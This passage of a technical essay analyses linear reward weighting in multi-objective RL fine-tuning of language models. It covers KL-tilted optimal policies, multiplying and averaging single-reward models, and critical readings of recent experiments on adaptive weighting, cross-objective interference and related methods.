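This need not cause trouble. Take one prompt and a network with a separate adjustable score for each response. The derivative of the weighted objective with respect to the score of response y is

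π(y) ( A(y) − E_π[A] ), where A(y) = w·r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ).

All probabilities are positive, so the derivatives are all zero only when A is the same for every response. By the earlier test for a tilted policy, π_w is therefore the only policy at which the gradient is zero, even though the objective is not concave in the scores. Training can still be slow, because the factor π(y) makes the derivative tiny for an unlikely response.

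Optimization researchers call the underlying property hidden convexity. Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, define it for a function to be minimized. There must be a change of variables u = c(x) that makes the function convex in u, the possible values of u must form a convex set, and c must be invertible. It must also satisfy

‖c(x) − c(y)‖ ≥ μ‖x − y‖

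for some μ > 0, so that points far apart in x never end up almost together in u. They prove that stochastic gradient methods then approach the global optimum for smooth problems, and they also treat a class of non-smooth ones.

One of the paper's examples shows why invertibility alone does not guarantee that gradient descent finds the optimum. Minimizing −x² over the interval from 0 to 1 becomes a linear problem in u = x², and this map is invertible on that interval. But the slope of −x² is zero at x = 0, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, even though x = 0 is the worst point. Restricting x to values above some positive number removes the problem.

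Hidden convexity does not guarantee fast convergence either. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite a function with this property and a single minimum on which any descent method started from a certain point needs exponentially many steps in the dimension to reduce the value by 75 percent. With momentum and noisy gradients, their bound for getting within δ of the optimum grows as 1/δ³, and it also increases as μ shrinks.

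In multi-step decision problems, the set of occupancy measures is convex. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) shows that if parameters and occupancy measures correspond one to one, every stationary point of policy search is globally optimal. *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* (2021) points out that this condition fails even for a simple table of scores, since adding a constant to all the scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged. It instead assumes a one-to-one correspondence near each parameter setting and parameters that can represent any policy, so its result still depends on what the network can represent.

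Jiang and colleagues' proof uses a one-to-one map from the action probabilities. It does not extend to a transformer's parameters, which are a different set of variables.

In the peaked family, training can fail even when the weights have a unique best policy. With weights (0.6, 0.4), the best policy is near a and has a weighted value of 0.50, but another local maximum, between c and b, has a value of 0.36. Gradient training that starts near b stops at this lower maximum, so a developer would see a poor compromise that the choice of weights does not explain.

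### Multiplying models trained on one reward each

Developers can avoid training a model for every weight vector by combining models that were each trained on one reward. Let π_i be the exact optimum for reward i, which is proportional to π_ref exp(r_i/β). Raise each π_i to the power w_i and multiply:

π_1(y)^(w_1) × ... × π_m(y)^(w_m) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w·r(y)/β).

The exponents of π_ref add up to one because the weights do. After rescaling, the product is exactly π_w, so m training runs are enough for the whole front. In the three-response example, response a has probability 0.997 under the optimal policy for one reward and 0.00005 under the optimal policy for the other. The square root of the product of the two probabilities is 0.0067 for a, 0.0067 for b and 0.0025 for c. Rescaling gives 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155, as before.

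*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds a method called multi-objective decoding (MOD) on this identity and derives similar formulas for several other divergences. The single-reward models must share the same reference. If they were trained with different penalty strengths β_i, their product is still a tilt of that reference, but with reward weights proportional to w_i/β_i.

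Without a suitable penalty, no such formula can exist. Shi and colleagues give an example with four responses and no penalty. The first response has rewards (1, −1) and the second has (−1, 1). Of the other two, one is a good compromise with rewards (0.5, 0.5), and the other has (0, 0). The model trained on the first reward always gives the first response, and the model trained on the second reward always gives the second. Both models stay the same whichever of the other two responses is the compromise, so nobody can identify it from these models alone. With a KL penalty, each model's probabilities determine its reward for every response, up to a constant.

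Errors in the single-reward models carry over to the product. Suppose each model's log-probability is within L of the exact optimum's for every response. Shi and colleagues bound the product's divergence from π_w by 2e^C L, where C is a limit on the reference policy's divergence from each of the models and their exact optima. In the three-response example, C is at least 4.2 and the factor 2e^C is at least 138. A direct calculation gives a better bound of 2L, whatever C is, because the weighted log-probabilities and the logarithm of the rescaling factor are each off by at most L. L can still be large for long responses, because errors in the log-probabilities of tokens add up.

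The identity applies to complete responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. Multiplying next-token probabilities and rescaling at every step produces a different policy from the one the identity gives. Suppose again that a and c share their first token.

| Equal-weight combination | Probabilities of a, b, c | Penalized values |
|---|---|---|
| Product over complete responses | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 | 0.476, 0.476 |
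| Product at each token | 0.645, 0.118, 0.237 | 0.717, 0.191 |

The token-by-token policy chooses the shared first token 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the exact tilt. After that token, one model nearly always continues to a and the other to c, so the product of their probabilities is small for both continuations. The exact tilt lowers the first token's probability to account for this, but the token-by-token policy rescales the products at the second step, so their small size has no effect on the first token. The token-by-token policy falls 0.022 short of the optimum for equal weights.

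MOD keeps the product of the probabilities of the whole text so far, but its main version picks tokens greedily. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may reduce performance. They also note that MOD does not yield a policy to sample from, so they could not directly measure its KL divergence from the reference. Its results therefore cannot be placed on the fixed-penalty front.

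Abdolmaleki and colleagues combine single-objective policies differently. At each training step, they compute the exact tilt π_i of the current policy for each objective, then fit the network π_θ by minimizing the weighted sum of the divergences KL(π_i, π_θ). If the network could represent any distribution, the result would be the mixture w_1 π_1 + ... + w_m π_m. In the three-response example, the equal-weight tilt dominates the equal mixture of the two single-reward optima. For a network limited to normal distributions, however, the best fit has the same mean as the mixture, so it is centered between the peaks. This may be why their method found the middle of the front in the experiment where linear weighting found only the ends.

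### Averaging parameters

Rame and colleagues average the parameters of the single-reward models instead of their probabilities. Their method, rewarded soups, starts every training run from the same pre-trained model and then uses the network with parameters

θ = λ_1 θ_1 + ... + λ_m θ_m,

with non-negative coefficients that sum to one. Generating text then takes one network, while MOD has to run all m.

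Rewarded soups rest on two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity, which here means that the averaged network scores at least the weighted average of the original networks' scores on every reward. The second is that the averaged networks cover the Pareto front. The second does not follow from the first, because choosing between two single-reward optima by coin flip also beats the average of their penalized values but is not Pareto-optimal.

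Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified case where each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and the rewards' curvature matrices have the same principal directions. They consider these assumptions reasonable when fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little, which a good pre-trained starting point encourages. Linear mode connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch.

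If fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer, averaging the parameters is equivalent to multiplying next-token probabilities and rescaling, because it averages the token scores. This gives an exact tilt for a single-token response and the token-by-token approximation for longer ones.

Averaging the parameters of single-reward networks does not always produce the optimal policy for a weighted sum of the rewards. Shi and colleagues construct a two-layer network with three responses and three rewards, each of which pays 1 for its own response and 0 for the others. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the optimal policy for weights (0, 1/3, 2/3) requires scores of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, up to a common constant. Averaging the single-reward networks gives scores of λ_1², λ_2² and λ_3², because each coefficient enters once in each layer. No coefficients that sum to one give the required differences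 between scores. In this example, however, using the weights as coefficients gives a policy only 0.005 below the optimum.

Averaging parameters can fail more severely because different parameters can produce the same policy. In an attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, two matrices called Q and K enter only through their product, so reversing the signs of both leaves the network's output unchanged. But averaging the matrices with their sign-reversed copies gives zero. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of sign reversal on two T5-large models, one trained for relevance and the other for factuality. Rewarded soups and MOD performed comparably on the original models. When the researchers reversed the signs of Q and K in the last two layers of one model, rewarded soups fell noticeably behind MOD, although neither model's policy had changed.

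## What training runs with several rewards have shown

Researchers who train language models on several rewards often report that fixed weights do worse than some newer method. This may be because no weights can reach the best compromise between the rewards, or because the right weights exist but the fixed-weight run did not reach that compromise. The experiments so far mostly support the second explanation, although nobody designed them to distinguish between the two.

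### The claim that fixed weights provably fail

In a 2025 paper on dynamic reward weighting, Lu and colleagues (a different group from Lu, Herman and Yu, who proved the convexity theorem) claim that fixed weights provably fail. They base this on two surveys of sequential decision problems, by Roijers, Vamplew and coauthors (2013) and Hayes and coauthors (2022). In those problems the claim holds for deterministic policies, but the language models in the 2025 experiments are stochastic. The algorithm samples eight answers to each problem and learns from the differences between their rewards.

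The cited result also applies only if the front has a dent. Lu and colleagues argue that it does because the objectives are highly non-linear and non-convex in the network's parameters. That description of the objectives is true, but it does not determine the shape of the front. For example, if a network has a separate adjustable score for each response, the expected rewards are non-linear in the scores, yet the network can represent every distribution that gives each response a positive probability. Dents can appear if the network can represent only some distributions, but the 2025 paper does not test for that.

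Two of its authors, Lu and Jiang, later took a more qualified position. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), they cite the theorem of Lu, Herman and Yu as an analysis of when linear weighting can recover the full front, but object that it relies on "strong non-determinism and numerical stability assumptions". A language model that samples its responses meets the non-determinism assumption.

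### Adaptive weights on mathematics problems

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the Math500 problems with three rewards, each 0 or 1. Accuracy requires the right final answer, conciseness requires a response shorter than the average so far, and clarity requires explicit steps, which the program detects from words such as "first" and "second". They tested three fixed weightings of accuracy, conciseness and clarity: (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0.334, 0.333, 0.333) and (0.25, 0.375, 0.375). The paper lists a KL coefficient of 0.001.

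They tested two adaptive methods with different optimizer settings, and retrained the fixed weightings for each. The table gives the results for GRPO. Each entry is an average over a run's non-dominated checkpoints.

| Optimizer settings | Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate, clipping | Accuracy-focused, fixed | 0.832 | 701 | 0.962 |
| | Accuracy-focused, hypervolume-guided | 0.850 | 619 | 0.970 |
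| | Balanced, fixed | 0.832 | 687 | 0.935 |
| | Balanced, hypervolume-guided | 0.825 | 683 | 0.955 |
| | Efficiency-focused, fixed | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |
| | Efficiency-focused, hypervolume-guided | 0.840 | 731 | 0.967 |
| Falling learning rate, almost no clipping | Accuracy-focused, fixed | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| | Balanced, fixed | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| | Efficiency-focused, fixed | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
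| | Gradient-based weights | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

After each training step, the hypervolume-guided method measures whether the new checkpoint extends the front found so far, then multiplies the whole weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which leaves the balance between the rewards unchanged. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the answers to a problem and divides by their standard deviation, so the factor cancels, except that it changes the weight of the rewards relative to any KL penalty inside the reward. The improvement from 0.832 accuracy and 701 tokens to 0.850 and 619 is therefore probably variation between runs. The other two pairs of runs fit this explanation, since the guided run was slightly less accurate in one and produced longer answers in the other.

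The gradient-based method shifts weight toward objectives whose gradients are large and point the same way as the gradients of the others. In these runs, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. With GRPO, the method matched the accuracy of the fixed weightings, and its answers were about a fifth shorter.

That is a real improvement over the runs beside it, but it isn't evidence of a gap in the front, because the fixed efficiency-focused weights had already reached almost the same point (0.837, 650 tokens and 0.970) with the other optimizer settings. The contrast is greater with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. Gradient-based weights gave 0.802, 1,202 tokens and 0.868, while fixed balanced weights with a constant learning rate gave 0.798, 872 tokens and 0.994. Changing the optimizer settings mattered more than changing the weights.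 For REINFORCE with a constant learning rate, the researchers reported the fastest of three runs.

The convergence analysis also gives a reason to doubt that adaptive weights reach new optima. It assumes that the step sizes for the weights have a finite sum, so the weights eventually converge. If the policy converges too, it does so at a point where the gradient of one fixed weighted sum is zero. Adaptive weights can change which of these points training finds and how quickly. Training did reach the front faster, with the average number of steps under GRPO falling from 71.5 to 62.6.

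Lu and colleagues' methods helped least where the objectives conflicted most. They report limited gains on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy. If the methods worked by reaching compromises that fixed weights miss, they should have helped most on these models.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang study a different complaint, that training on a weighted reward improves some objectives while others get worse. They call this cross-objective interference. Their analysis begins with one idealized training step, which maximizes the expected score s minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the current policy. The solution is a tilt of the current policy by exp(ηs). For a small step size η, the expected reward on objective i changes by

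η Cov(r_i, s) + terms of order η²,

with the covariance taken over the current policy's responses and averaged over prompts. An objective therefore improves if responses with higher scores also tend to do better on that objective. This is the earlier result that the derivatives of expected rewards are covariances, applied to one step.

Their two-mode example has two responses, one good and one bad for a given objective. If the score ranks the bad one higher, each step raises the log-odds of the bad response by η(s_bad − s_good), and the expected reward on that objective falls towards its minimum. Suppose the good response scores 0.4, the bad one 0.6, and η is 1. Starting from even odds, the bad response has probability 0.88 after ten steps. If the reward is 1 for the good response and 0 for the bad one, the expected reward has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12.

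The final policy can still be Pareto-optimal. After t idealized steps of size η from the reference policy with a fixed score s, each reference probability has been multiplied by exp(tηs), up to rescaling. This is the tilted policy for a penalty strength of β = 1/(tη), so each step produces a policy that is optimal for a smaller β than the last.

The score on one objective can rise at first and then drop below its starting value. Suppose a model usually gives a useless response, with rewards (0, 0) for accuracy and brevity. It sometimes gives a long correct answer, (1, 0), and rarely a short wrong one, (0, 1). The reference probabilities of these three responses are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and the weights are 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity.

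| 1/β | Expected accuracy | Expected brevity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 1.86 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 3.88 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.45 |

Accuracy rises while the average score is below 0.4, the score of a correct answer, because correct answers then score above average. Once short answers push the average above 0.4, accuracy falls and ends below its starting value. Yet in every row, no other policy has expected rewards at least as high on both objectives with as little divergence. A developer who dislikes the last row can put more weight on accuracy or use a stronger penalty.

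### Interference in practice

Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining objectives. Five work on the rewards: linear weighting, the gradient-based weights of the 2025 paper, a Lagrangian method, a smoothed version of Tchebycheff weighting, and PAMA. The other four combine the gradients of the separate objectives. Most runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and the REINFORCE++ algorithm.

They counted an objective as suffering interference if it fell from its peak by more than both a noise threshold and 15 percent of its range while another objective improved. They ran the nine methods and one of their own on MATH-500 with REINFORCE++, using three models. Interference occurred in 19 of these 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of the 19 runs used two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the other used linear weighting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

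The drop also occurs under Tchebycheff weighting and all four gradient methods, so a gap that only linear weighting leaves cannot explain it. The outcome also depends on the model, which is unsurprising because the exact front depends on the reference policy.

Runs on a single objective show how strongly the rewards compete. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base.

| Training objective | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Tokens |
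|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Accuracy is 0.176 lower with equal weights than with training on accuracy alone, but the answers are less than a quarter as long, which looks like an ordinary trade-off. The clarity-only run is more suspicious because its clarity score is 0.044 lower than the equal-weight run's. Exact training on clarity alone would maximize the clarity score minus the KL penalty. At a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty could explain the gap only if the equal-weight policy's KL divergence from the reference model were about 44 units larger. Without the divergences, there is no way to tell whether that was the case or the clarity-only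 run fell short of its optimum.

The covariance law does not explain the fall in accuracy on MATH-500 either. There, fewer than 1 percent of training prompts had a negative covariance, but accuracy under linear weighting still fell from about 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang attribute such mismatches to the fact that the law describes only one step. But many small steps with positive covariance should add up to an increase if the policy can change freely on each prompt. A network shares its parameters across prompts, though, and the researchers measured covariance on 300 training problems and accuracy on 100 others, so a policy could improve on the first set and get worse on the second.

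The conciseness reward compares each response's length with the running average for all earlier training responses. As the model writes less, this average falls, and a response that used to earn the reward no longer does. The Pareto front for these rewards therefore moves during training, and conciseness scores from different runs are not on the same scale. The experiments with Qwen3-8B have the same problem.

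Interference also appeared in other tasks. On XSum, a summarization dataset, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while faithfulness, the share of the model's own text that overlaps with the reference, rose from 0.155 to 0.794. Training therefore more than doubled the total of the two scores, even though the summaries became too short to be useful.

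### Raising a weight when an objective falls behind

Lu and Jiang's remedy, called COVER, tracks the covariance between each reward and the signal that drives the policy update. If a moving average of this covariance drops below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight. Otherwise it leaves the weight unchanged, although the objective's share of the total still falls when another weight rises.

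On MATH-500, with the highest accuracy target Lu and Jiang tried, COVER raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. Conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859, the average answer grew from 116 to 189 tokens, and the weight on accuracy ended at 74 percent of the total. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective at the expense of conciseness and does not improve all of them. The result could be another point on the same Pareto front. Training with the accuracy weight fixed at 0.74 from the start would test this.

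A similar control used IFEval, a test of instruction following. Its helpfulness reward was the number of words divided by 150, capped at 1. With equal weights, helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value.

| Weights on helpfulness, instructions, conciseness | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.863 |
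| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

As the fixed weight on helpfulness rises, helpfulness rises well past its starting value and the model follows fewer instructions. The earlier decline therefore resulted from the chosen weights. The run in the second row uses COVER's average weights. COVER followed more instructions than that run, which Lu and Jiang take as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. But COVER was less helpful, so neither dominates the other on those two scores.

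### One model for every weighting

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, compared single models that take the weights as an input, such as Panacea, with separately trained models. Their method, MAESTRO, writes the weights into the prompt as percentages ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and trains with PPO on the matching weighted reward.

MAESTRO also learns which weights to train on. It shifts the distribution from which it draws weights towards those for which the current policy scores poorly, whereas Panacea keeps this distribution fixed. Some weightings have low optimal values, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the policy is far from its optimum. To reduce this problem, MAESTRO compares rewards by their rank within a batch when it updates the distribution.

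All methods started from LLaMA-2-7B. For two objectives, Lee and colleagues evaluated 11 weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The table gives training times for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Separate PPO run for each weighting | 11 | 101.94 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.37 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.53 |
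| MAESTRO | 1 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded that of the separate runs and lay outside Panacea's across the weightings. If training were exact, no shared model could beat a separate model on the weighted objective the separate model was trained for. So either the separate runs fell short of their optima, or MAESTRO moved further from the reference model, which a plot of rewards would not show. If the separate runs did fall short, lack of computing time is an unlikely cause, because each took about 9.3 GPU hours, slightly more than MAESTRO used for all weightings together.

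Linear weighting itself cannot explain Panacea's shortfall, because MAESTRO trains on the same weighted sums. When Lee and colleagues drew the weights mostly from the middle of the range, the front for harmlessness and helpfulness came out well, but the front for humour and helpfulness collapsed. Drawing more weights near the ends recovered it, so linear weights could reach the part of the front that the earlier training had left out.

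In the summarization task, many of the 11 points dominated one another. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the two reward models scoring responses almost independently, which leaves little to trade off. But for exact optima at a fixed β, if the covariance is near zero for each prompt, moving weight away from an objective must lower its expected reward, by the formula from the Gaussian example, so no point should dominate its neighbour. The dominated points therefore suggest noise or incomplete training.

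### Choosing the mix of training data

*A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares weighted sums with a worst-case method in a different setting, bilevel optimization. The outer problem chooses how to mix training datasets, and the inner problem trains Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the mixture. The objectives are validation losses, rather than expected rewards, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

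A method that minimizes the largest weighted loss outperformed two bilevel algorithms that add the losses with linear weights. But the algorithms also differ in how they solve the inner problem, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of linear weighting. It also provides little evidence about the middle of the front, since each preference vector puts 0.96 on one criterion and 0.01 on each of the other four.

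In the exact version of this problem, with the usual log-probability losses, an unrestricted model reproduces the mixture of the datasets' distributions, as in supervised fine-tuning. Each validation loss is then a convex function of the mixing proportions, so every Pareto-optimal mixture minimizes some weighted sum of the losses.

Zhang and colleagues plot 1/loss so that higher is better, but this scale can make it look as if linear weighting would miss a point that it actually finds. Suppose three mixtures have losses of (1, 3), (1.9, 1.9) and (3, 1). Equal weights on the losses select the middle one, because its average loss is 1.9, compared with 2 for the others. On the inverted scale, the points are (1, 0.33), (0.53, 0.53) and (0.33, 1), and the middle one lies well below the line between the other two, so it appears to be out of reach.

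### Training with little or no KL penalty

The exact argument assumes a KL penalty with β above zero, but current practice often doesn't meet this condition. Lu and Jiang set the penalty to zero for two of their nine methods, and Lee and colleagues write their objective as expected weighted reward, with no KL term.

Even when training keeps a KL penalty, the penalty can be too weak to matter. With three rewards of 0 or 1, equal weights of 1/3 and β = 0.001, meeting one more criterion multiplies a response's odds by e³³³, or more than 10¹⁴⁴. The optimal policy would almost always produce a response that meets as many criteria as possible, even if the reference model hardly ever does. Algorithms that rescale rewards change the effective β, but not enough to affect this conclusion.

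Without a KL penalty, linear weights still reach the whole front for unrestricted policies, but with the ties and jumps described earlier. In practice, the length of training determines how far the policy moves, as in the idealized steps of the covariance law. A front of checkpoints from one run, like those for Qwen3-8B, therefore combines policies that correspond to different penalty strengths. Real training follows the idealized steps only roughly, but the comparison explains why a checkpoint front and a fixed-penalty front can differ in shape.

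### Rewards that training rescales

GRPO normalizes the weighted reward within each prompt's group of responses. This preserves the balance between objectives on each prompt, but dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty on prompts where the responses' rewards differ little, as if β were smaller there. The resulting policy is still a tilt of the reference policy on each prompt, but it generally doesn't give the best tradeoff between reward and KL averaged over prompts, because that requires the same β on every prompt.

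GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalizes the advantage of each reward separately and then adds the results. In their tool-use task, this keeps the reward with the wider range from dominating, as it would in a plain sum. Separate normalization also turns each weight w_i into an effective weight w_i/σ_i, where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i among the responses to one prompt.

When accuracy and conciseness rewards of 0 or 1 have equal nominal weights, dividing each by its standard deviation can make their effective weights unequal. If four of a prompt's eight responses are correct and seven are concise, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.33, so the effective weights are 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on conciseness. If seven are correct and four are concise, the weights are reversed. If all eight are concise, conciseness has no influence on that update. The weights therefore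 differ between prompts and change as the policy learns. A policy that follows different weights on different prompts is usually not Pareto-optimal on average.

Developers can balance the ranges without this side effect by measuring each reward's standard deviation once, over many responses from the reference model, and dividing the reward by that constant throughout training. This amounts to a fixed choice of weights, so the theory still applies.

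### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would use rewards that stay fixed during training, which excludes running averages and per-batch normalization. It would use the same β for all weights, large enough to influence the result, and report each policy's KL divergence alongside its expected rewards. SURF reported summarization results with the KL term included, but for only six weightings.

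The earlier bound on how fast the policy changes with the weighting can be used to calculate how many weightings are enough. For two rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a sweep of 101 evenly spaced weights guarantees that every exact optimum is close to one in the sweep, with the probability of any set of responses differing by at most 0.025. With 11 weights, the guaranteed limit is 0.25. At β = 0.001, guaranteeing 0.025 under this bound would take 10,001 weights. At the 9.3 GPU hours that Lee and colleagues needed per run, 101 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 940 GPU hours, not counting repeats with different random seeds.

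Two checks would show whether the runs have converged. The first scores every trained policy under every weighting, using penalized values. Under each weighting, the policy trained for it should score highest. If another policy scores higher, the policy trained for that weighting falls short of the optimum by at least the difference. The second check is the earlier test for a tilted policy. Among responses to the same prompt, a regression of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) on the rewards should give the weights divided by β as coefficients, with small residuals.

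The researchers would then train comparison policies with adaptive weights, Tchebycheff weighting or any other method, using the same β and the same amount of compute. If a comparison policy scores higher than the linear policy under any weighting in the sweep, the linear run for that weighting was undertrained. If it never does, some random mixture of the linear policies is at least as good on every objective, within an error set by the spacing of the weights. The comparison policy could still reveal a dent in the network's front if no single linear policy comes close to matching it on all objectives. The researchers could repeat the test with a larger network, which can represent more policies, to see whether the dent shrinks.
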